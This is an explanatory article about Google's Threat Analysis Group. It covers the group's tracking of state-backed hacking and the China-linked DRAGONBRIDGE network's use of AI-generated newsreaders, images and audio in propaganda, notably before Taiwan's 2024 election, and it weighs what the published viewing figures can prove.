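# Google's Threat Analysis Group and its tracking of AI-generated influence operations

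## How the Threat Analysis Group began and how it worked, 2010 to 2020

The Threat Analysis Group (TAG) was a team at Google that tracked government-backed hackers and covert propaganda campaigns on the company's products, including Gmail, YouTube, Blogger and the Android app store. It closed the operators' accounts, blocked their websites, warned their targets and published some of what it learned. In the 2020s its reports began to cover propaganda made with artificial intelligence, such as videos in which a synthetic newsreader delivers a political script. In 2024 Google merged TAG with the intelligence staff of Mandiant, a security firm it had bought two years earlier.

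The team is valuable to anyone studying the misuse of AI because it had access to Google's internal data. An outside researcher can watch a suspicious YouTube channel's videos and see the public view count, but Google's staff can also check where the channel's owner signs in from and which other accounts share the same details. The Wall Street Journal's *Inside Google’s Team Fighting to Keep Your Data Safe From Hackers* (2019) described a team that used data from across Google's widely used products to identify hackers. However, almost nobody outside the company can check its figures.

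### Operation Aurora and the founding of the team

In mid-December 2009 Google detected an intrusion into its corporate network. On 12 January 2010 its chief legal officer, David Drummond, disclosed in a blog post, *A new approach to China*, that attackers operating from China had stolen intellectual property, though he did not specify what. The same attackers had targeted at least twenty other large companies. The attacks became known as Operation Aurora.

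Drummond wrote that a primary goal of the attackers was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. They largely failed, getting into two accounts and seeing only subject lines and details such as the date of creation. The investigation also found that outsiders had been routinely reading the mail of dozens of people in the United States, China and Europe who campaigned for human rights in China, most likely after stealing their passwords with fake messages or planting malicious software on their computers. Strengthening Google's own network would not have protected these people, because the outsiders had not broken into Google to read their mail.

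Drummond blamed an attack "originating from China" but did not accuse the Chinese government. He also announced that Google would no longer censor its Chinese search engine. On 22 March, the company began redirecting Google.cn visitors to an uncensored service in Hong Kong (Google, 2010).

Accounts differ slightly on when TAG began. BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper that covered a 2022 briefing by TAG's director, Shane Huntley, reported that the team was founded in 2010 in response to Aurora. In *Protecting users from government-backed hacking and disinformation* (November 2019), Huntley wrote that Google had invested in the area "for over a decade", which points to 2009 or earlier. These accounts can both be true if Google had people working on the problem before it formed a named team. According to a later biography from CYBERSEC, a security conference in Taiwan, Huntley joined Google in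 2010 from a technical post in the Australian government and cofounded TAG.

The team was small for its job. The Wall Street Journal reported that it had 27 people in January 2019, and BusinessDay reported 55 in 2022. In his 2019 post, Huntley wrote that the team was tracking more than 270 groups from more than 50 countries. Google was still giving the same figure in August 2024, so it is better read as a rough indication of scale than as a running count.

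### From a suspicious email to a named group

Most of the hacking TAG dealt with was phishing, in which messages lure someone into typing a password into a fake sign-in page. The rest involved malware, software that gives an attacker control of a device or copies its contents. TAG's work started with either a user's report or a pattern in Google's own monitoring. In an example from Huntley's post, TAG found in 2017 that Sandworm, a Russian hacking group, was adding malicious code to legitimate Android apps and uploading the altered versions to the app store to reach users in South Korea. Eight such apps drew fewer than ten installations each. A year later Sandworm tried again through the hacked account of a Ukrainian developer who had an app with more than 200,000 installations. Google's scanners, which by then had rules for this family of malware, caught the altered app at upload, and nobody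 installed it.

Analysts then have to decide which incidents belong together. *Uncharmed* (Rozmann, Koksal and colleagues, 2024) shows how Mandiant did this for APT42, an Iranian group that TAG called CALANQUE. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a hacking group judged to work for a state.) Mandiant sorted the group's web addresses into clusters by what they imitated. One cluster imitated newspapers such as The Washington Post, another imitated file-hosting services and generic login pages, and a third imitated link shorteners and undeliverable-mail notices. Mandiant also linked break-ins to the cloud accounts of legal firms and charities to APT42, because the web addresses overlapped with those from earlier password thefts and the intruders searched for documents about Iran.

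This is an inference from habits and equipment, and different companies draw the boundaries differently. Microsoft's Mint Sandstorm and Proofpoint's TA453 overlap with APT42 but may not match it exactly. According to Google's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026), exact comparisons are rarely possible because no two organisations see the same activity. The post also gives APT42 its current name, CALANQUE ION.

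Once TAG had identified a campaign, it suspended the attackers' Google accounts, reset passwords on accounts they had entered, and added their web addresses to Safe Browsing, the list of dangerous sites that Chrome and other browsers use. It also sent users warnings, which Google had introduced in *Security warnings for suspected state-sponsored attacks* (2012), before TAG had much of a public profile. A warning meant that Google believed a government-backed attacker was trying to get into the account, not that the attacker had succeeded.

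Google (2017) explained that it never told recipients which government it suspected, and that it often sent warnings to whole groups at once, some time after the event. It did this to stop attackers from working out which of their actions had exposed them, according to Google's *Countering threats from Iran* (2021).

The number of warnings sent to users is the closest public measure of this work. Huntley reported more than 12,000 between July and September 2019, sent to users in 149 countries, over 90 percent of whom had been targeted by password phishing. *Identifying vulnerabilities and protecting you from phishing* (Gidwani, 2020) gave a total of almost 40,000 for 2019, nearly a quarter fewer than in 2018. Toni Gidwani, a manager at TAG, credited the fall partly to better protections, which had made attackers slower and more deliberate. That may be right, but other things also affect the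 figure. By October 2021 the year's count had passed 50,000, nearly a third above the same point in 2020, and Google attributed most of the rise to one unusually large Russian campaign. The total counts people TAG noticed as targets and doesn't show how many attacks succeeded or how many TAG missed.

### APT42 and the American presidential campaigns

Google's *Iranian backed group steps up phishing campaigns against Israel, U.S.* (2024) describes APT42's methods almost from start to finish. TAG linked the group to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of the armed forces with its own intelligence service. In the six months before the August 2024 post, the United States and Israel accounted for roughly 60 percent of APT42's known targeting.

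The attackers first used open-source marketing and social media research tools to find a target's personal email address, which might lack the protections common on work accounts. They then tried to sign in, or started the password-recovery process, to see what second proof of identity the account required. Their first email to the target was usually harmless. The sender might pose as a researcher at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, a think tank, and propose a video meeting. The meeting link led to a fake sign-in page, sometimes hosted on Google's own free website service. A tool that TAG called GCollection captured the password, along with the one-time codes and device PINs meant to protect the account if the password was stolen. The attackers could then sign in with the right credentials from what looked like the right part of the world. They often changed the recovery address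 or created extra passwords so that they could return.

In May and June 2024, APT42 tried this on the personal accounts of roughly a dozen people connected with President Joe Biden or former President Donald Trump, including current and former officials and campaign staff. TAG blocked many of the sign-in attempts, but APT42 got into the personal Gmail account of a prominent political consultant. Google secured compromised accounts, warned the people targeted, referred the matter to law enforcement in early July and told campaign officials that foreign state activity was rising. In mid-August it was still seeing attempts, by then also against people around Vice President Kamala Harris, but none succeeded. Over six months, TAG had also taken down APT42's pages on Google's website service in more than 50 similar campaigns, though APT42 could rebuild the pages.

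Google's *How we're tackling evolving online threats* (2020) described Iranian phishing of Trump campaign staff that year and named the attackers as APT35. In 2024 Google wrote that it had disrupted attempts by APT42 on both campaigns in the 2020 race, and in 2026 it listed APT35 and APT42 as separate groups. Either TAG had found further attempts or it had revised its attribution of the earlier ones. Attributions in these reports are analysts' judgements at the time of writing and can change.

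### Influence operations become a second task

Google began reporting publicly on propaganda campaigns after the 2016 US election. In *Security and disinformation in the U.S. 2016 election*, Walker and Salgado (2017) announced that the company had found limited activity by people linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake social media accounts. An accompanying findings sheet listed $4,700 in advertising, bought through two accounts. The post credited Google's information security team in general. By August 2018 Google was naming TAG as a team that did this work, and Huntley later described setting up small groups within TAG to do it.

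An influence operation, which Google also calls an "information operation", is a deceptive and coordinated attempt to sway an audience, usually through accounts that hide who runs them. Google (2019), in the white paper *How Google Fights Disinformation*, argued that algorithms cannot tell whether a claim about current events is true, but that some deception shows up in behaviour, as when a news site claims to report from Bordeaux while its account activity places it in New Jersey. On this view, an influence operation is defined by conduct, so it can include accurate stories, and a person who sincerely posts a falsehood is not running one. Using AI to make a video does not by itself make it part of an influence operation either. The white paper already listed AI-generated audio and video as a risk to prepare for, and warned that no detector of it would be perfect.

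To identify an influence operation, analysts have to show that seemingly independent accounts have a common operator. A fake sign-in page is incriminating by itself, but a video praising Iranian foreign policy is an opinion, and a mistake by the analysts silences someone who merely holds it.

The fullest public example from these years is Google's *An update on state-sponsored activity*, first published in August 2018. FireEye, a security company that Google paid for intelligence, had reported nine suspicious accounts: three for email, three on YouTube and three on Google+, Google's social network at the time. TAG and its colleagues searched internal data for others. They found technical data linked to internet addresses belonging to Iran's state broadcaster, IRIB, and website ownership and account registration records that matched the broadcaster's. Google removed 39 YouTube channels, six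 blogs and 13 Google+ accounts. It reported 13,466 US views of the relevant videos, or about 345 per channel. The count excluded views from other countries, so the total audience remains unknown.

TAG sometimes did not name the organisation behind a campaign. In August 2019, when Google disabled channels posting about the Hong Kong protests, Huntley wrote only that the discovery was consistent with what Facebook and Twitter had announced about China. Culliford and Dave (2019) noted in a Reuters report that he had not said where the channels came from. That November, he described 28 YouTube channels that campaigned against independence for the Indonesian provinces of Papua and West Papua, but did not name their operator. The finding was consistent with a report by the investigative group Bellingcat.

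### The TAG Bulletin

Until 2020 these disclosures came out irregularly. On 27 May 2020, Google's *Updates about government-backed hacking and disinformation* introduced a quarterly list, the TAG Bulletin, which the company hoped would help researchers and confirm security firms' findings. In a few sentences, a typical entry gives the number of accounts closed on each product, usually a country, the subject of the posts, and any outside organisation that supplied leads or reported similar activity.

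The first entry in the first edition of Google's *TAG Bulletin* (2020), which covers January to March, concerns the International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM), a network of websites that recycled Iranian state material. It reports that in January Google closed three YouTube channels linked to Iran, that they reproduced IUVM content about American oil policy and Iran's strikes into Iraq, and that Graphika, a firm that analyses online influence campaigns, had supplied leads. Google did not name the channels, give evidence for the link to Iran, or provide subscriber or view figures. Because the videos are gone and the channels were not named, outsiders cannot examine the material themselves.

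Graphika's April 2020 report on IUVM gave much more detail about the same network than Google's entry did. Graphika named the accounts it suspected and reported that they had fewer than 5,000 followers in all. It found two Facebook pages, supposedly Ethiopian and South African, that had appeared on the same day and once published the same photographs a minute apart. It traced an apparently African news site to IUVM through a shared Google Analytics number, a code that website owners use to measure traffic. It also noticed that one Instagram profile picture resembled an AI-generated face. Graphika concluded that IUVM plainly served the Iranian government, but said that nobody had yet tied it to a specific actor in Iran. On attribution, Google's entry says only that the network was "state-sponsored". Graphika also mentioned a suspended YouTube channel, IUVM Syria, with 16 subscribers. It may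 have been one of Google's three, but the Bulletin doesn't give enough detail to tell.

The rest of that first edition follows the same pattern. Its seven entries cover 277 YouTube channels, and each cites Graphika, Facebook or Twitter. The citations provide reassuring corroboration, but they also make it impossible for a reader to tell what TAG discovered itself. None of the entries describes how the operators made their material, so they would not show whether a campaign had used AI.

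Google usually said it disclosed little because technical details would help people who wanted to abuse its services. That is a fair reason to withhold the signals that expose a hidden operator, but a weaker one for leaving out view counts, which operators could see on their own channels and which Google had published in 2018. The omission began to matter more almost immediately. In Google's *TAG Bulletin* (2020) for April to June, three entries on a spam-heavy network linked to China, which Google later called DRAGONBRIDGE, covered a total of 2,596 channels but gave no indication of how many people had watched them.

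## DRAGONBRIDGE and its first AI-generated presenters, 2019 to 2023

The network behind those 2,596 channels had drawn attention the year before, during the protests in Hong Kong. Google took down 210 YouTube channels in August 2019. According to Google's *Maintaining the integrity of our platforms*, the operators had used VPNs, which hide where a user is connecting from.

After removing accounts that it linked to the Chinese state, Twitter published more than 3.5 million of their tweets, and analysts at Graphika searched them for leads. In *Cross-Platform Spam Network Targeted Hong Kong Protests*, Nimmo, Eib and Tamora (2019) noticed that several of the accounts kept linking to one YouTube channel, which mostly attacked Guo Wengui, a Chinese billionaire in New York who had fallen out with the Communist Party. Searching for the channel's video headlines, they found other YouTube channels,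 Twitter accounts and more than 120 Facebook accounts and pages that mixed similar material with cats, dancing and recipes. The spam seemed to be camouflage for the political posts, so they named the network "Spamouflage Dragon". Mandiant and Google call it DRAGONBRIDGE.

Investigators took years to say much about who ran DRAGONBRIDGE. In 2019 Graphika thought the work was too hasty and unskilled to be state-backed. Google described the network as "linked to China" without publishing its evidence. In August 2023 Meta connected it to people associated with Chinese law enforcement and removed about 7,700 Facebook accounts, according to DW's *Meta uncovers world's 'largest' spam campaign to boost China* (2023). SecurityWeek reported that Ben Nimmo, a Meta official and the lead author of Graphika's 2019 report, explained the finding to the press.

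### Filler, second-hand accounts and fake applause

Most DRAGONBRIDGE posts have no political message. TAG found clips of animals, landscapes, food and sport, often with blurred pictures or garbled sound. The operators forgot to remove the "Lorem Ipsum" placeholder text from one video. A small fraction of the accounts also post, mainly in Chinese, about current events, praising China or criticising the United States.

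Nobody outside the network knows for certain why it posts so much filler, but two proposed explanations would make the filler useful even without an audience. Graphika's 2019 explanation was that it dilutes the political posts and may help an account get past YouTube's automated checks. In *Spamouflage Goes to America* (2020), Nimmo, François and colleagues suggested that some of the accounts might belong to commercial spammers who rented them out, in which case the filler could be left over from their ordinary business.

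The operators also rarely build their accounts from scratch. TAG found that they bought Google accounts from bulk sellers, and that some of these accounts had earlier been used in money-making schemes and then gone quiet. Graphika's 2019 report described a YouTube channel called Michael Welsh with more than 796,000 views, nearly all of them for episodes of *The Good Life*, a 1970s British comedy. The channel stopped posting in 2016 and resumed in June 2019 with a video urging Hong Kong's people to support the extradition law that had set off the protests. That video got 45 views, and later ones averaged about 30. A channel's lifetime views can therefore be almost useless as a measure of the audience for its propaganda.

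Accounts in the network like, share and comment on one another's posts to make videos look popular. In July 2020, one video about the closure of China's consulate in Houston had ten views and 53 likes on YouTube, and a copy on Facebook had five views and 101 likes. On other videos, half a dozen accounts with unrelated names posted identical comments. Analysts use patterns like these to distinguish this activity from authentic engagement, meaning views, comments and subscriptions from real users.

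### From Hong Kong to American elections

The network's subjects followed the news. In early 2020 it defended China's handling of Covid-19, and in June it began posting videos in English about the pandemic, racism and policing in the United States. One video attacking an American plan to restrict Chinese technology appeared less than 36 hours after the plan was announced. That August, more than two dozen of the network's channels posted or commented on a video about voters who regretted supporting Donald Trump. One copy had over 14,000 views, but Graphika advised scepticism about that number because the copy had no comments and its channel had probably changed hands.

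In a later TAG review, *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024*, Butler (2024) wrote that the network had criticised both presidential candidates in 2020 without openly backing either. Google stated in an October 2020 post that TAG had found no significant coordinated campaign to influence American voters on its platforms. The post also described this network and its videos on American affairs, so TAG evidently did not consider them significant.

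Mandiant found the operation active on 30 social media platforms and more than 40 other sites (Serabian and Foster, 2021, *Pro-PRC Influence Campaign Expands to Dozens of Social Media Platforms*). In April 2021, the accounts called on Asian Americans to protest in New York on the 24th. Mandiant found no evidence that anyone came, but the accounts claimed the protest was a success and posted a doctored photograph of a different rally, held in Jamestown, New York.

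In June 2022, Mandiant exposed a more narrowly targeted campaign against Lynas, an Australian mining company that planned to build a plant in Texas to process rare earths, a group of metals for which the United States relied heavily on China. Defense One (2022) reported that accounts posing as Texas residents objected to the plant on environmental grounds. The network later criticised two more companies, Appia and USA Rare Earth, according to the Mandiant text published by HSToday. CyberScoop's *Chinese influence operation aimed to protect Beijing's stake in rare earth mining* (2022) described the attempt to stir up protests against Lynas as unsuccessful. Mandiant had seen only limited engagement from people who seemed real, but it worried that tailoring messages to a local audience in the same way could work in other American disputes.

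Two months later, when the Chinese military held drills around Taiwan, the network briefly stopped using its usual filler as camouflage. Its channels rapidly uploaded polished military videos with matching titles and hashtags, and called on President Tsai Ing-wen to surrender. TAG noted the lack of filler, which suggests the operators could do without it when a subject mattered enough.

Before the American midterm elections that November, the network tried to discourage voting. One September video argued that the answer to America's problems was to "root out this ineffective and incapacitated system" rather than vote for anyone, according to The Hill's *Pro-Chinese disinformation group attempts to undermine US political system, influence voters* (2022), which cited Mandiant's research. Google removed channels that pushed similar themes.

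### TAG's figures for 2022

TAG published its first detailed numbers on the network's audience in January 2023, in Google's *Over 50,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity disrupted in 2022*. Google counts each takedown, such as disabling one channel or one blog, as an "instance". The total covers YouTube, Blogger (a blogging service) and AdSense (Google's system for placing ads on other people's sites).

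| Measure | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Instances disrupted | Takedowns on all three products in 2022 | More than 50,000 |
| YouTube channels disabled | Channels Google closed in 2022 | 53,177 |
| Channels without subscribers | Share of those channels that nobody followed at the time of removal | 58% |
| Videos without views | Share of those channels' videos that had never been played | 42% |
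| Videos with fewer than 100 views | The same videos, including the unwatched ones | 83% |
| Blogs with ten or fewer views | Share of the blogs Google closed in December 2022 | Nearly 95% |
| Blogs without comments | The same December blogs | More than 96% |
| Accounts terminated | Google accounts closed over the network's whole life | 100,960 |

Accounts of the review differ on the number of channels. The Record's *Google shut down thousands of pro-Beijing disinformation channels on Taiwan, COVID-19* (2023) gave 56,771, while Pan, in *Pro-China propaganda network floods Google's YouTube with spam, political messages* (2023), gave 53,177, the figure in Google's own post. It is unclear why the figures differ, but both articles gave the same percentages.

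These figures are strong evidence that DRAGONBRIDGE as a whole had almost no audience on YouTube and Blogger. Google added that in the rare cases where people seemed to respond, nearly all of the activity came from the network's other accounts. The figures are less informative about the propaganda itself, because most of the videos were filler and Google did not give separate numbers for the political ones, which might have done better or worse than the rest.

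Google's figures also don't show whether channels drew few subscribers because their videos were dull or because Google removed them quickly. A channel that Google closes within days has little time to gain subscribers, and in 2020 Google credited its aggressive takedowns with keeping the network from building an audience. Graphika did find some exceptions. In its fourth report on the network, it found that a few tweets had reached influential users and a few dozen videos had appeared on YouTube channels with significant followings. Graphika called these successes sporadic, but they were the first measurable reach it had seen from the network.

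In *5 Year Spam*, researchers at Clemson University questioned whether DRAGONBRIDGE's operators wanted an audience. They suggested that the operation might be trying to overwhelm discussion of certain subjects, such as Chinese critics living abroad, so that real users could not talk about them normally. If so, a post could work by cluttering search results even if nobody opened it. Testing this would require data on what people saw when they searched for those subjects, which TAG's view and subscriber counts do not provide.

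### Synthetic faces, then synthetic presenters

The network's first known use of generative AI was for profile pictures. In 2020 Nimmo and colleagues noticed that some accounts praising its videos had portraits that seemed to come from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a machine-learning system that can generate photographs of people who do not exist. GAN portraits of the time always put the eyes in the same place. The analysts made eight of the portraits semi-transparent, overlaid them and found that the eyes lined up. They warned that better generators might soon defeat this test. The faces made the commenters slightly more believable, but Graphika found no sustained engagement from real users.

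The network's videos already had computer-generated voices when, in late 2022, Graphika found two that also had computer-generated presenters. It published its findings in February 2023 as *Deepfake It Till You Make It*. The clips carried the logo of "Wolf News", an outlet that probably never existed. One was about the American government's alleged hypocrisy over gun violence, and the other was about the importance of cooperation between China and the United States for the world economy. Both combined the network's usual stock images and news footage with a newsreader talking to the camera.

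Graphika's analysts first took the newsreaders, a man and a woman, for paid actors. A reverse image search then turned up the same two people in unrelated marketing videos in English, Arabic, Romanian and Spanish. In an advertisement for freight brokers, the man introduced himself as "Mr. Cruise" and said he was an avatar. The analysts traced the pair to Synthesia, a British company that offers ready-made presenters for customers' videos, and found both faces in its public catalogue under the names Jason and Anna. The catalogue match is unusually good evidence because it does not depend on judging whether a face looks artificial.

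Synthesia said on its website that it did not tolerate political content and screened what its customers made. The company did not immediately respond to questions from the news agency AFP, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *AI deepfake news anchors found in pro-China footage on social media* (2023). Synthesia subscriptions started at $30 a month, and the software could produce a video in minutes. None of the Wolf News videos that Graphika identified had more than 300 views, and their scripts were full of grammatical errors.

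Graphika had not previously seen a state-aligned operation use video of invented people. TAG's review, published less than two weeks earlier, listed experiments with human narrators and with a talk show hosted by "a real person on-camera", but did not mention AI presenters. Graphika had at first mistaken avatars for actors, and TAG could have made the same mistake, though neither company published anything to suggest that TAG had.

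The next two findings came from Mandiant, by then part of Google. Cantos, Riddell and Revelli (2023), in *Threat Actors are Interested in Generative AI, but Use Remains Limited*, reported that in March 2023 DRAGONBRIDGE had used several AI-generated images to portray American leaders negatively. Eliot Higgins, a journalist, had made one of them with the image generator Midjourney and said so on Twitter, apparently to demonstrate what the tool could do. His statement confirms the image's origin and shows that the network copied it rather than generated it. Mandiant did not explain how it had established that the other images were synthetic. It saw no significant engagement with any of these posts.

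In May 2023 Mandiant told its customers about another AI-generated presenter, in a short video made to look like a news segment. Cantos and colleagues made the finding public that August and judged that the operators had probably used a self-service platform from D-ID. They did not publish their reasoning or a view count, so the case is harder to assess than Wolf News. Butler later wrote that Mandiant had not observed significant engagement with the video. If the attribution is right, the network had used at least two commercial services and did not need to develop its own technology.

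According to Butler, some DRAGONBRIDGE accounts outside Google's platforms drew more responses from seemingly real users in 2023, mainly on X (formerly Twitter). This was one of the network's few modest successes. The accounts posed as Americans, copied real people's posts, posted AI-generated images and joined "follow trains", in which users agree to follow one another. Because they used these tactics together, there is no way to tell how much the images contributed.

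### The view at the end of 2023

By late 2023 the companies watching DRAGONBRIDGE broadly agreed that AI had made its material cheaper and faster to produce but had not helped it attract an audience. Graphika considered efficiency the main benefit of the Wolf News avatars. In the Reuters report *AI use rising in influence campaigns online, but impact limited* (2023), Mandiant vice president Sandra Joyce said there were "not a lot of wins" for such campaigns. Meta said the network was the largest covert influence operation it knew of but had been unsuccessful.

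This judgement about AI rested on a handful of videos and images, and a maximum view count had been published only for the Wolf News clips. It also concerned the tools in use at a time when Mandiant had not yet seen an influence operation use large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Google later reported that DRAGONBRIDGE had used Google's own assistant, Gemini. The only related case Mandiant knew of was from February 2023, when DRAGONBRIDGE accounts accused ChatGPT of applying different standards to China and the United States after a Chinese balloon had crossed American airspace. Cantos and colleagues expected language models to help operators write for foreign audiences, and thought that highly realistic fabrications might be more persuasive than older ones. They wrote that adoption was limited and might stay that way in the near term.

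## The AI-generated campaign before Taiwan's 2024 election and its audience

DRAGONBRIDGE soon made much greater use of its synthetic presenters. On 13 January 2024 Taiwan was to elect a successor to President Tsai Ing-wen of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), who was stepping down after two terms. China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and had pressured it throughout Tsai's presidency. The DPP's candidate was her vice-president, Lai Ching-te. In the days before the vote, the network posted thousands of videos and comments on YouTube to promote a false "secret history" of Tsai. Butler called it the largest DRAGONBRIDGE campaign using generative AI that TAG had seen.

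### The document and its presenters

The "secret history" was a 318-page document that falsely accused Tsai of corruption and promiscuity. In *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* (2024), the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, traced it to Zenodo, a website where researchers share data. Operators linked to DRAGONBRIDGE had posted a document there claiming that Covid-19 came from the United States. Someone had removed most of the secret history's metadata, but the rest showed that the file was created with a Chinese word processor rarely used outside mainland China.

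On 2 January, accounts linked to the network began posting about the document on X, Facebook, Reddit, WeChat and TikTok. They also sent the link to well-known Chinese-language commentators. ASPI counted at least 490 YouTube videos about it between 4 and 10 January. TAG's count of "thousands" is compatible with ASPI's because it includes comments as well as videos, and Google could see material that outsiders had missed.

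Most of the YouTube accounts were created between 5 and 8 January and had uploaded no other videos, according to Taiwan AI Labs' *2024 Taiwan Presidential Election Information Manipulation AI Observation Report* (2024). The operators usually used second-hand accounts and posted animal videos, but did neither this time, which made the new channels easy to spot. The political scientist Austin Wang publicly exposed them on the morning of 9 January, and YouTube suspended all the channels that ASPI had found. If the suspensions came soon after the last of those videos, most of the channels lasted less than a week.

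In many of the videos, an AI-generated host read from the document in the style of a news broadcast. Butler wrote that some looked realistic at first glance, while others were plainly computer animation. A Taipei Times caption reproduced by Newsweek Japan mentions hosts resembling newscasters, foreigners and Santa Claus. The operators used several commercial products, which may partly explain the uneven quality. ASPI identified a presenter from D-ID that was available only to paying subscribers, and another that seemed to come from Weta365, an app made by the Chinese company Mobvoi. Some videos had also been processed with CapCut, an editing program from TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

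None of this required much labour. *Seeing is not believing (part II)* (Li, 2024) reports that the Taiwan FactCheck Center tried readily available software and found that a user could make a good-quality AI film in under thirty minutes. At that speed, one person could have made the 490 videos in about six working weeks, and a small team in a few days.

The network also commented under real users' videos, linking to its own videos and to the document. A comment under a popular video can reach people who would never find a week-old channel, and the view counts of the network's own videos don't include those readers. Butler said the campaign also appeared on other sites, including Instagram, Medium and smaller forums. Alongside this campaign, the network published more familiar election material with robotic voices and stock footage, including a song against voting for the DPP.

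Google's bulletin for the first quarter of 2024 lists 5,306 of the network's YouTube channels as removed in January, up from 1,953 in December. The January entry describes the network's content only as Chinese and English posts "about China and U.S. foreign affairs" and does not mention Taiwan, the election or AI. TAG did not describe the campaign in detail until June, more than five months after the vote.

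### What Microsoft and Taiwanese researchers found

Microsoft, which calls DRAGONBRIDGE "Storm-1376", described a wider range of AI material in *Same targets, new playbooks*, published in April 2024. In December 2023 the network promoted AI-generated images that counted down the days until voters could remove the DPP. The images accused Lai of embezzlement and used the simplified Chinese characters of the mainland rather than Taiwan's traditional ones. On election day the network posted audio, probably AI-generated, in which Terry Gou, a businessman who had already left the race, seemed to endorse one of the remaining candidates. Microsoft had not previously seen a state actor use AI content to try to influence a foreign election. It said Storm-1376 created the content in two of the campaigns it listed and amplified several others, so the network did not make all the AI material that Taiwanese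 voters saw.

Microsoft agreed with TAG about the results. It reported that YouTube had acted on the Gou audio before many people heard it, and Microsoft's *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content* (2024) found little evidence that Chinese AI content had swayed opinion in the United States or elsewhere. Because Microsoft did not publish audience figures for the Taiwanese material, its assessment adds a second expert opinion but does not independently confirm TAG's measurements. Microsoft also warned that such content might become more effective.

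Sources agreed less about who had directed the campaign. According to Daily Maverick's *China may be behind fake videos of Taiwan's leader, report says* (2024), an unnamed Taiwanese security official told the Taipei Times that the campaign resembled the work of China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency, and that the videos used phrases uncommon in Taiwan. ASPI instead pointed to DRAGONBRIDGE's known links with Chinese law enforcement. TAG linked the network to China without naming an agency.

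Some Taiwanese academics made the campaign sound much more successful than TAG did. Hung, Fu and colleagues wrote in *AI Disinformation Attacks and Taiwan's Responses during the 2024 Presidential Election* that the "secret history" flooded the major platforms, reached Wikipedia and spread rapidly among the public. They drew on news reports, government documents and fact-checkers' publications, and gave no audience figures for the document or the videos. Hundreds of accounts can flood a platform with posts that hardly anyone reads. The flooding is therefore compatible with TAG's description of a tiny audience, but the claim of rapid public spread is harder to reconcile with that description.

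Facebook may explain part of the difference. Li wrote that Taiwan's Investigation Bureau found that Facebook pages, some run from Cambodia and Myanmar, had promoted AI-generated election videos. The videos then spread to local Taiwanese groups about entertainment, religion and community affairs. Google cannot count views inside a Facebook group, so its data would miss an audience there. Analysts at Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, left the question of influence open at a press conference after the election. Taiwan News reported that they found it difficult to separate genuine public opinion from manipulation.

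### What the viewing figures can prove

According to TAG's June 2024 report, Google disrupted more than 65,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity on YouTube and Blogger in 2023 and more than 10,000 in the first quarter of 2024, bringing the network's lifetime total to more than 175,000. The first-quarter figure is consistent with the quarterly bulletin, whose entries for the network from January to March add up to 9,713 channels and 588 blogs.

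Butler's audience figures cover the channels and videos that YouTube removed in 2023. The last column below is simple arithmetic from his rounded numbers.

| Measure | Google's figure | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Channels with no subscribers | 80% of more than 57,000 | 45,600 |
| Videos with no views | 30% of more than 900,000 | 270,000 |
| Videos with fewer than 100 views, including none | More than 65% | At least 585,000 |
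| Videos with 100 views or more | Not given; the remainder | Up to 315,000 |

All of these videos were taken down before 2024, so none of them was part of the January campaign. About the "secret history" videos, Google said only that they had "practically no engagement from organic users" and that the Taiwanese press had noticed their low view counts.

The 2023 figures show that much of DRAGONBRIDGE's work was wasted, because many of its videos were never played, but even they do not establish by themselves that the network lacked a real audience. If about 315,000 videos had at least 100 views each, they had at least 31.5 million views in total. Whether the network had a real audience depends on who was behind those views.

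Butler answered that almost all the engagement came from the network's other accounts. Google could know this better than anyone else, but it did not publish its method or explain how it classified people who watched without signing in. Butler also did not define "engagement", which might mean views or only likes, comments and subscriptions. Some of the views may also date from before the operators bought the accounts. His conclusion may well be correct, but outsiders cannot repeat the analysis behind it.

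The share of channels without subscribers rose from 58 percent in 2022 to 80 percent, which suggests a smaller following. Yet the share of videos with 100 views or more also rose, from 17 percent to as much as 35 percent. Artificial views would explain this, because a bot can play a video without subscribing to the channel. It would also make sense if real people were finding the videos through YouTube's search and recommendations but had no wish to follow the channels. Butler did not comment on the change.

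View counts are also a poor guide to opinion. Wang studied a different piece of AI content from the same election, a Lai campaign video altered so that Lai seemed to admit to having an illegitimate child. Accounts on X, Facebook and TikTok released it together on 9 January. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *AI-Generated Disinformation in the 2024 Taiwan Presidential Election* (2025), Wang found no significant change in opinion as a whole, but supporters of Lai's opponents rated him more negatively after the video spread. Wang compared opinion before and after, in a week when newspapers were also reporting the rumour and a fake DNA test was circulating, so the video may have had little to do with the change. Wang also did not attribute the video to DRAGONBRIDGE. Still, a campaign that makes one side angrier could matter without changing average opinion, and TAG's figures could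 not show that.

### Whether AI made any difference

Butler also concluded that DRAGONBRIDGE's AI-generated videos and images had not brought it significantly more engagement from real viewers. To test this, Google would have to compare AI-generated videos with ordinary ones on the same subject, from similar accounts, after the same time online. Google published no such comparison and did not say how many of the 900,000 videos used AI.

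The "secret history" campaign cannot replace that test, because the effect of its new presenters can't be separated from other factors. Its channels were also new, and its subject was a sexual and financial scandal days before an election. Most importantly, YouTube removed the videos quickly, which left them little time to collect views. The low counts are good evidence that the removals worked, but much weaker evidence about whether people would have watched an AI-generated newsreader for longer.

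Other false videos did find viewers in Taiwan that month. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Election Interference and Information Manipulation*, YouTube and TikTok clips claiming to give eyewitness accounts of vote tampering surged around the election, and some drew millions of views. A supposed witness to fraud may be more interesting than a synthetic host reading from a 318-page document. If so, the network failed to attract viewers because of its material, and better avatars would not have helped.

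Mandiant saw a few DRAGONBRIDGE accounts draw more responses on X in 2023, which slightly weakens Butler's conclusion. He gave no numbers for these accounts, and AI-generated images were only one of their tactics, so they are a reason to doubt that AI content always fails but do not show that it helps.

### "Shadow Play"

A month before the election, ASPI's *Shadow Play* (2023) described a much larger counterexample to the idea that AI-made propaganda goes unwatched. It identified at least 30 English-language YouTube channels that praised China and criticised the United States. The channels had 730,000 subscribers and had published more than 4,500 videos since mid-2022. Those videos had just under 120 million views, an average of roughly 27,000 each. ASPI thought the campaign might be among the most successful China-related influence operations ever seen on social media.

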